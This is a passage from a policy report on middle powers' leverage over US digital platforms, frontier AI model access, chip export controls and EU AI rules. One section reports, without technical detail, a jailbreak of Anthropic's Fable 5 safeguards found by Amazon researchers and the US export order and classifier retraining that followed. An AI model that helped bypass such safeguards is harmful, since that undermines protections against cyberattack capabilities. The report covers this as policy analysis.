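The United States has also asked countries to promise in advance not to tax its platforms. In October 2025 it signed agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia and announced a framework with Thailand. The two signed agreements bar digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", according to KPMG's *Trade agreements with Cambodia, Malaysia, and Thailand include commitments* (2025). The words "in fact" matter because a tax with high thresholds may treat all companies alike on paper and still fall mostly on American ones. The *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* also bars Malaysia from discriminating against American digital services more generally. Indonesia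 made a similar promise on taxes in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

Regfollower pointed out that none of the first three countries had a digital services tax when it made the promise. They lost no revenue at the time, but they gave up a tax that could become valuable as their digital markets grew. In return they expected lower American tariffs than they would otherwise have faced.

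That benefit soon shrank because the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreements were meant to reduce in February 2026. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on all countries, so those that had made concessions paid the same rate as those that had made none, as the WTO Center, a Vietnamese trade information service, observed. The center also reported that Malaysia had cancelled its agreement, but in June Malaysia's trade minister still described the pact as unratified, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

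In July the United States imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies, citing forced labour. Malaysia's rate was 10%, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). On 17 November Trump and the Thai prime minister confirmed a trade agreement in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026). Eight days later American officials proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, citing excess manufacturing capacity. The list in EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026) includes Thailand, Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia and India, which had abolished its digital levies, but not Britain, which still had its digital tax.

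The November proposal shows that the promises gave countries little protection. As in Fearon's model of repeated concessions, the United States remained free to ask for more. The proposal was about manufacturing, so it is not evidence that Washington punished countries for keeping their promises.

### Platforms, exports and market size

The table ranks these countries by how much they rely on American buyers. The export figures are approximate shares of goods exports in 2024.

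| Country | Exports going to the United States | Digital services tax |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 76% | Withdrew a 3% tax before the first payment |
| Cambodia | 38% | Had none, promised not to introduce one |
| India | 18% | Abolished its 2% and 6% levies |
| Britain | 16% | Kept its 2% tax, has signalled it may reconsider |
| Malaysia | 13% | Had none, promised not to introduce one in an agreement unratified as of June 2026 |
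| France | 8% | Kept its 3% tax |
| Turkey | 6% | Is cutting its rate from 7.5% to 2.5% |

Dependence on exports to the United States fits the pattern fairly well at the extremes. Canada had the most to lose and gave way within two days, while France sells relatively little to the United States and kept its tax. The fit is weaker in the middle. India and Britain had similar export shares but behaved differently, and Turkey made a large cut despite exporting little to the United States. Other interests, such as defence ties or hopes for a wider deal, may explain these cases, but seven countries are too few to separate their effects.

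Dependence on the platforms is a weaker explanation. People in Britain and France rely on them about as much as people in Canada do, and no major platform left a country because of a digital services tax. Companies sometimes withdraw a service that earns them little. After a Canadian law required platforms to pay news publishers, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. Google, whose search engine is much less useful without news, agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. Canada had leverage over Google but not Meta because only Google had much to lose by dropping news.

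A large market gives a government more leverage over the companies than over the American government. India dropped its levies despite having more users than almost any other country, though each brings in far less advertising revenue than a European does. The EU has the richest large market outside the United States and can answer tariffs with its own. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The next day Trump announced an investigation that could lead to tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Those tariffs would fall on European exporters with no connection to search engines or app stores, just as the dispute over patents put India's clothing makers at risk.

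## Access to the strongest AI models

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, mostly run on computers that belong to their developers or to cloud companies such as Amazon. A customer sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, but does not get a copy of the model. The supplier can therefore cut off a customer, or a whole country, by refusing further requests.

When a leader stops selling a machine or a medicine, the buyer keeps what it already has. If Germany had fallen out with Sweden in 1903, the Swedish navy's Telefunken sets would have gone on working, and a country with a year's stock of HIV tablets has a year to find another supplier. The extra time helps the buyer negotiate because it does not have to settle at once. A government that relies on a model hosted on the developer's servers has no such reserve, so its fallback is whatever other model it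 can switch to that day. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and run them without the developer's permission.

### Mythos before the ban

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its AI model Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the scheme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology and finance companies and then added about 40 American software companies. The companies were meant to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

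Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Each organisation still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Around the same time, after weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the European Union access.

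American officials already had some influence over the list. They approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China, and Anthropic cut it off at their request. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the company, said the suspicion was baseless. The dispute damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

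### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released that model on 9 June in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

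The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. The Commerce Department then used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order reached the company at 5.21 pm Washington time. By 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

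In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models, as opposed to the chips that run them. Under American rules on "deemed exports", giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could not block foreigners without also blocking Americans.

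The worldwide shutdown was probably intended. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an American official says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. On that account, the ban on foreigners was a quick legal way to withdraw a product and was not aimed at the allies. This would also explain why the order barred only foreigners, even though a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal.

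### Was the order justified?

The government feared that the jailbreak would give anyone the hacking abilities of Mythos, because both versions used the same underlying model. Officials also pointed to possible misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. On the day the order ended, the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). According to reports based on anonymous sources, officials feared that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos.

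Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so this standard would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

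Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem because it had filed to go public. But cybersecurity experts supported its main point in an open letter, writing that other leading models had the same weakness. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable from foreigners denied China little, at least in this case. Still, the government had grounds to doubt the company's safeguards. It ran its own tests, and its experts rejected Anthropic's first round of changes as inadequate.

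The order's legal basis was also open to question. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems used over the internet. In some cases, American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Policy researchers were more concerned about the effect on other countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a global crisis, and that controls just before release do nothing to slow the development of stronger models. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the United States was "inaugurating an era" of using its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. Renda's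 claim is too strong if Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone, but it fits events later in June better.

### What other governments did in 18 days

Britain asked for an exemption from the American order. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a source who put the chances at zero, and American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for one ally. An exemption would also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic could not tell who was British.

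The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron of France discussed the options with Amodei and the heads of other AI companies. He argued that Europe needed the models to protect its power, water and health systems. At the end of the summit, the leaders jointly promised to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of AI, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported.

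In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that they did so while Washington was restricting their access to the strongest AI models. They may have wanted secure supplies for their own reasons, but they do not appear to have made access a condition of joining. An EU spokesman did set one limit, saying that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation".

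### How the order ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies tested their changes. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. On 26 June, in a letter described by Fortune (2026), Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American. On 30 June he lifted the order entirely, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

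Lutnick said Anthropic had undertaken to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure.

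A common scale would also help foreign governments better predict when Washington would step in. The promises of early access, however, went only to the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic did not submit its latest model for British testing in September.

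None of the known foreign efforts changed the outcome. Britain got no exemption, the G7 discussions produced no scheme before the order ended, and the official explanation for the reversal is technical fixes that American agencies approved. Allied complaints may have added to the pressure, since Bessent and Lutnick both heard them at Évian. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets gave more weight to industry criticism and the fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but that the politics behind the reversal remain unclear.

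Other countries probably benefited from Anthropic's inability to check nationality. Because Americans had lost Fable too, American businesses also wanted it back. Mythos 5 had only a few users and Anthropic knew exactly who they were, so the government could distinguish American organisations from foreign ones and let the American ones back in first. On 1 July the company was still working with officials to restore access for its international partners. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could exempt American users and would have fewer opponents in Washington.

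OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accepted limits without an export order. In late June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The government later removed these limits too.

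### Guaranteed access by contract

Since June, researchers have looked for ways to make access harder to withdraw. Chatham House proposes that countries offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries host secure data centres for the companies on similar terms.

These contracts would protect a country from a company that changed its mind or raised its prices. They would have done little on 12 June, because the order came from the American government and threatened the company with criminal penalties. A contract could still oblige a supplier to keep an older model running, which would have helped in June because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

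A data centre gives the host country more leverage because it is a sunk investment, which in Vernon's model weakens the company's position. The host could tax the data centre or cut off its power. But the host probably could not keep the AI model running against the company's wishes, because a site secure enough to satisfy the US government would be designed to stop the host from copying it.

A promise from the American government would be more useful, but its recent record is discouraging. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia made concessions in trade agreements in 2025 and 2026 and were still on the list for new tariffs in November.

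### Bargaining together

The G7 talks were the closest countries have come to bargaining jointly over access. Joint bargaining helps only if losing several customers at once hurts a company more than losing them one at a time. Suppose ten countries each pay an AI company 10 a year. The company needs 70 a year to train its next model, which would earn it another 60.

| Countries that refuse to buy | Revenue left | Can it train the next model? | Company's total loss | Loss per refusing country |
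|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | Yes | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | No | 100 | 25 |
| 6 | 40 | No | 120 | 20 |

Three countries gain no leverage by acting together, but adding a fourth raises the harm from losing each one from 10 to 25. If one of the four then makes a separate deal, the harm from losing each of the others falls back to 10. Britain's request for an exemption on the eve of the summit was a small example of the temptation to make such a deal.

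Real companies may also be harder to pressure than the one in the table. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion in a single funding round, which could probably make up for some lost sales. A boycott would hurt the company, but the government decides whether to block exports, so the allies would have to count on American companies to lobby for them. A "trusted partners" scheme would also leave out most latecomers, and Chatham House expects it to increase their fears of falling behind in cybersecurity.

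### Open-weight models

Governments cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. How much this protects a country depends on the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a country that loses access to the best models can switch to an alternative and lose little. If the gap is large and progress is fast, the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict its best models. Middle powers, the advanced or large economies that have no frontier models of their own, would then depend on controlling something else the United States needs.

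Open-weight models were only a few months behind the best public ones in late 2026, so they are a good fallback for most purposes. They are less useful for cyber defence, because much of the value of a model like Mythos lies in finding flaws before attackers have similar tools. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months. The 18-day ban took up 5% to 10% of that head start, and foreign partners waited longer. A country relying on open-weight models would miss much of the head start with each such model.

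Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so switching to them changes whom a country depends on. The developers cannot take back models the country has already downloaded, but they can stop releasing new ones. The country is still better off than if it relied on a hosted model, because it can keep using what it has while it looks for another source.

### A jointly built frontier model

Some analysts want middle powers to build a frontier model together. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed the idea with the podcast host Tom Reed on 19 June, a week into the ban. He would set up something like a private company, free to hire leading engineers, and have each government pay for it as it would for a warplane, without expecting a profit. The United States might respond with tariffs or withhold chips and intelligence, so members would need to threaten to restrict its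 supplies of chipmaking equipment. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

Europe's experience with Ariane is somewhat encouraging because the conditions the United States placed on launches strengthened the case for a rocket that later ended Europe's dependence. But a late rocket can still launch satellites, whereas a frontier model that arrived a year late would have to compete with better models that anyone can download for free. The coalition would therefore have to keep pace with the leaders for years, and a member that lost patience could go back to buying American models.

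As a fallback, Leicht suggests that each country specialise in whatever will still be scarce if AI makes intelligence abundant. Even then, the United States would have more leverage and a reason to develop its own supply. Meanwhile, governments are mixing these approaches. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from the last part, but the description matches what the EU did in June.

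### Models that stay inside the company

All these proposals assume that companies will sell their best models to someone. A company might instead keep its strongest model for its own use because it thinks the model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for a similar reason. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model with those abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards a week later, but a company might not solve the problem so quickly for a stronger model.

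If a company keeps its best model for internal use, neither foreign nor American customers can use it, even without a government order. A contract for every model on sale would not cover it. Threatening to stop buying would also be less effective, because the company has already given up sales of that model, though it would still need revenue from its older ones. A foreign government might instead ask for the right to test internal models, or to use them for defence on the same terms as American agencies. It would need to make those requests to Washington as much as to the companies, and they would be more urgent if the companies used the models to develop stronger ones.

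The *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the French presidency published on 9 November 2026, describes advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all" as a shared interest. These two aims conflict if the strongest models are too dangerous to release. A latecomer that demands access to such a model would be asking for something that may be unsafe to have, while the company that built it would keep using it.

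## AI chips and data centres

An open-weight model protects a country from an order like the one of June 2026 only if the country has computers to run it on. The strongest AI chips depend on a chain of companies in a few countries, and several of these companies control a step that nobody else could take over for years.

### Who makes what

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, using light to print circuits onto silicon. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment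 and many of the chemicals. The data centres that house the chips need sites with a great deal of electricity.

Chipmakers and their suppliers depend on each other. ASML's EUV machines use a light source made in California, and TSMC's factories run on American tools and software. The United States therefore claims the right to control many foreign-made chips and machines, as it did with Huawei's chips in 2020.

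Raw materials give a country less leverage than the ability to process them. China is the largest source of raw silicon, but *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses. Chatham House thinks electricity could be the main bottleneck by 2030 and might give middle powers their greatest potential leverage. But electricity probably gives any one country less leverage than ASML gives the Netherlands, because many countries can supply it.

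### The three-tier rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy AI chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, could each buy the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips until the end of 2027. A company that met security conditions could get a separate allocation that did not count against its host country's.

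The main requirements never took effect. On 13 May 2025, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American partners. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to the middle group, so those countries had a powerful ally in Washington.

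Afterwards the United States bargained with one country at a time. In July 2025 Trump also ordered an export programme in which groups of American companies offer complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government help on financing. These packages make it easier for a latecomer to start but harder to switch suppliers later, because replacing one part may mean replacing the rest.

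### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offered money, cheap energy and fast construction. During Trump's Gulf tour, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building the campus's first large computing cluster, Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American partners.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The limit under the abandoned rule was about 50,000 over three years. Under the terms reported at the time, G42 would get about a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at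 home. G42 had already cut its ties with Chinese suppliers.

Deliveries have lagged far behind announcements. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and Humain (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Even if Humain had received all of them, it would have had less than 6% of the chips it planned to buy. In October 2026 Humain announced a further 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts of capacity, to be built in stages. The National reported that 50 of those megawatts were for an American customer (*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

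The UAE obtained better terms in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its government agencies can import advanced chips without a licence, as can eight American companies operating there, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. State-owned companies are generally not covered. To get these terms, the UAE accepted a time limit for its leading AI company, G42, and G42's subsidiary Core42. Their permission lasts until 6 April 2027, and they must either become American companies by then or apply again.

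The Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department put at more than $1 trillion. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised another possible motive, saying that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Either way, few latecomers could offer as much. Saudi Arabia, which also had money and energy, did not get the same status.

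Chatham House presents the UAE as having aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength. This fairly describes what the UAE obtained, but the department can withdraw the exemption as easily as it granted it. The department made the rule without inviting public comment, as the law allows for export controls.

### Countries that hold a bottleneck

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the eighteen favoured allies. The table compares the other concessions they received with the limits that they or their companies placed on sales to China, largely under American pressure.

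| | Step it holds | Concessions from the United States | Limits on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Exemption from a 2024 American rule on foreign-made chip tools | No EUV machines since 2019, and licences for some older models since 2023 |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | The same exemption | Licences for 23 types of equipment since 2023 |
| South Korea | Fast memory | Yearly licences to equip its companies' factories in China | No advanced AI memory without an American licence since 2024 |
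| Taiwan | Fabrication | Lower tariffs, in return for $250 billion of investment in the United States | No advanced AI chips for Chinese customers since 2024 |

Most of these concessions only spared the four from new restrictions. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, got their exemption for imposing similar controls themselves. The favoured status of 2025 is also weak evidence of leverage. New Zealand and Norway had it too without controlling any comparable step, so being an ally seems to have mattered more.

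South Korea's terms became less secure. Samsung and SK Hynix used to have standing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that annual licences replaced it, so the United States can now reconsider the terms every year. Hancock lists the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, among the bills members of Congress hope to attach to the annual defence law.

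These countries could in principle refuse to supply the United States, but they depend on it for defence, and their companies would lose their best customers. Openly threatening to cut off supplies can also destroy a supplier's advantage. Liu cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers.

Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, recommend offering something the other side needs continually. Ukraine lets partners train AI models on its battlefield drone videos but not take the videos away, so they have to come back for new ones. ASML has a similar advantage because its machines need regular servicing. Taiwan's position may weaken because TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and each factory it builds there makes the United States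 a little less dependent on the island. The factories will also be sunk investments in the United States, which by Vernon's logic gives Washington more power over TSMC.

The United States brought many of these countries together in Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, India in February, and the EU and several European governments in June. Taiwan contributed to the first meeting as a guest. The members promise to cooperate on supply chains and investment, but the founding declaration does not guarantee anyone chips. Together they control most of the supply chain outside China, so the other members could bargain jointly with Washington, but they are unlikely to do so through a group the United States set up.

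### China's rare earths

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets.

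The United States and China reached a truce in June. In July the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets.

The dispute resumed that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed companies, under what is known as the affiliates rule. On 9 October China announced much broader export controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing was copying the American practice of controlling foreign products that contain American technology.

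Trump and President Xi Jinping settled this round in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the United States suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October controls and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. Both countries can still reimpose their restrictions.

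In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of refusing it by default. The chips must pass through the United States for testing and incur a 25% tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Sales to China also cannot exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

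Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) describes records that a congressional committee released in November. Over six months, American companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese groups, and the government approved 879,868, about a quarter.

China clearly used rare earths to get the affiliates rule suspended, because the two sides exchanged one for the other. The evidence that rare earths also led the United States to allow H200 sales is weaker, since Nvidia had lobbied for the sales and the tariff brought in revenue. China also had a partial alternative in its own chips, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Like Germany in 1903, China had both something to withhold and a domestic industry.

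China's leverage over rare earths may not last. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the company that runs the main American rare earth mine and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. But replacing China's refineries will take years, and the United States still needed a truce.

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But Chinese companies could rent time on chips that others owned. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

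The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, places two restrictions on remote access to chips. The first requires exporters to get a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million on the government's scale of chip performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them, a small fraction of a large data centre. Computing for online shopping and social media recommendations is exempt.

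Second, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely routes to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. The department also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

Good relations with Washington did not keep countries off this list. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. Indonesia and Malaysia had signed trade agreements with the United States, and Thailand confirmed its own the day after the department filed the rule.

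### Does a data centre give its host power?

If Vernon's obsolescing bargain applies to data centres, Malaysia should be a good example. Its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

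Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the American rule the day before it took effect. The government planned to notify all 117 approved projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that the supply of new chips had stopped.

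Unlike a mine, a data centre loses much of its value quickly. Suppose a company spends 40% of its investment on a building and power supply and 60% on chips that lose a fifth of their original value each year. When the site opens, the whole investment is at stake, and the host could seriously harm the company by cutting off the power. Five years later the chips are worth nothing, so the company has only 40% of its original investment at stake, and the host needs new chips costing another 60% to keep the site competitive. The host's leverage is greatest just after a delivery and weakest when the next one is due. Nvidia keeps some influence between deliveries through software updates and repairs.

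The American government also controls chip deliveries without owning the data centres, so pressure on an owner would not remove that control. The exemption for American companies makes things harder for Malaysia, because the owners with the most influence in Washington have less reason to oppose the rule. The June order on Fable 5, by contrast, hurt American businesses too.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim seems to have accepted this. On 1 December he agreed to the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had to consider the American companies investing in its semiconductor industry. Those investments made him more cautious, probably because Malaysia wants more of them, which is the opposite of the effect Vernon's model predicts. His refusal will help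 other investors only if they can get chips without American permission, most likely from China.

Most of the money for the Abu Dhabi campus has come from the host country. G42 is building a site that will be worth much less if the United States stops sending chips, so completing it may weaken the UAE's position. The UAE would gain power if electricity became so scarce that American companies had nowhere else to go, which Chatham House thinks is possible.

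The department is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by mid-February to continue. The five listed countries would have a better chance of changing the terms if they asked together, but each has a reason to ask alone, since it can hope for a separate exemption like the UAE's.

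## European and United Nations rules for AI

The European Union has no company at the AI frontier, but it has about 450 million consumers. It used access to this market as leverage when it wrote the first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act of 2024. Most other governments that depend on foreign models have written guidelines instead, and many developing countries have sought a say in AI governance through the United Nations.

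### What the AI Act requires of model makers

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the models, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though its maker can argue that it is an exception. The maker must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, and keep it secure. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty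 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that the Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline.

The rules cover any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The AI Office can demand information, run its own tests, and restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a model maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a 3% fine equals about 55 days of European sales. Paying the fine would be much cheaper than leaving Europe, but a rich company might also find it cheaper than complying.

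Withdrawing a model would hurt the company more, but it would also hurt Europeans who use it. In June 2026 European leaders were asking for more access to American models, so a threat to ban the best one would not have been very convincing. A threat to ban a model with close rivals is more credible, because its users could switch.

### What applies in late 2026

| Rules | Start date | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
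|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | None |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Start date unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 | Added |
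| High-risk systems that stand alone | December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

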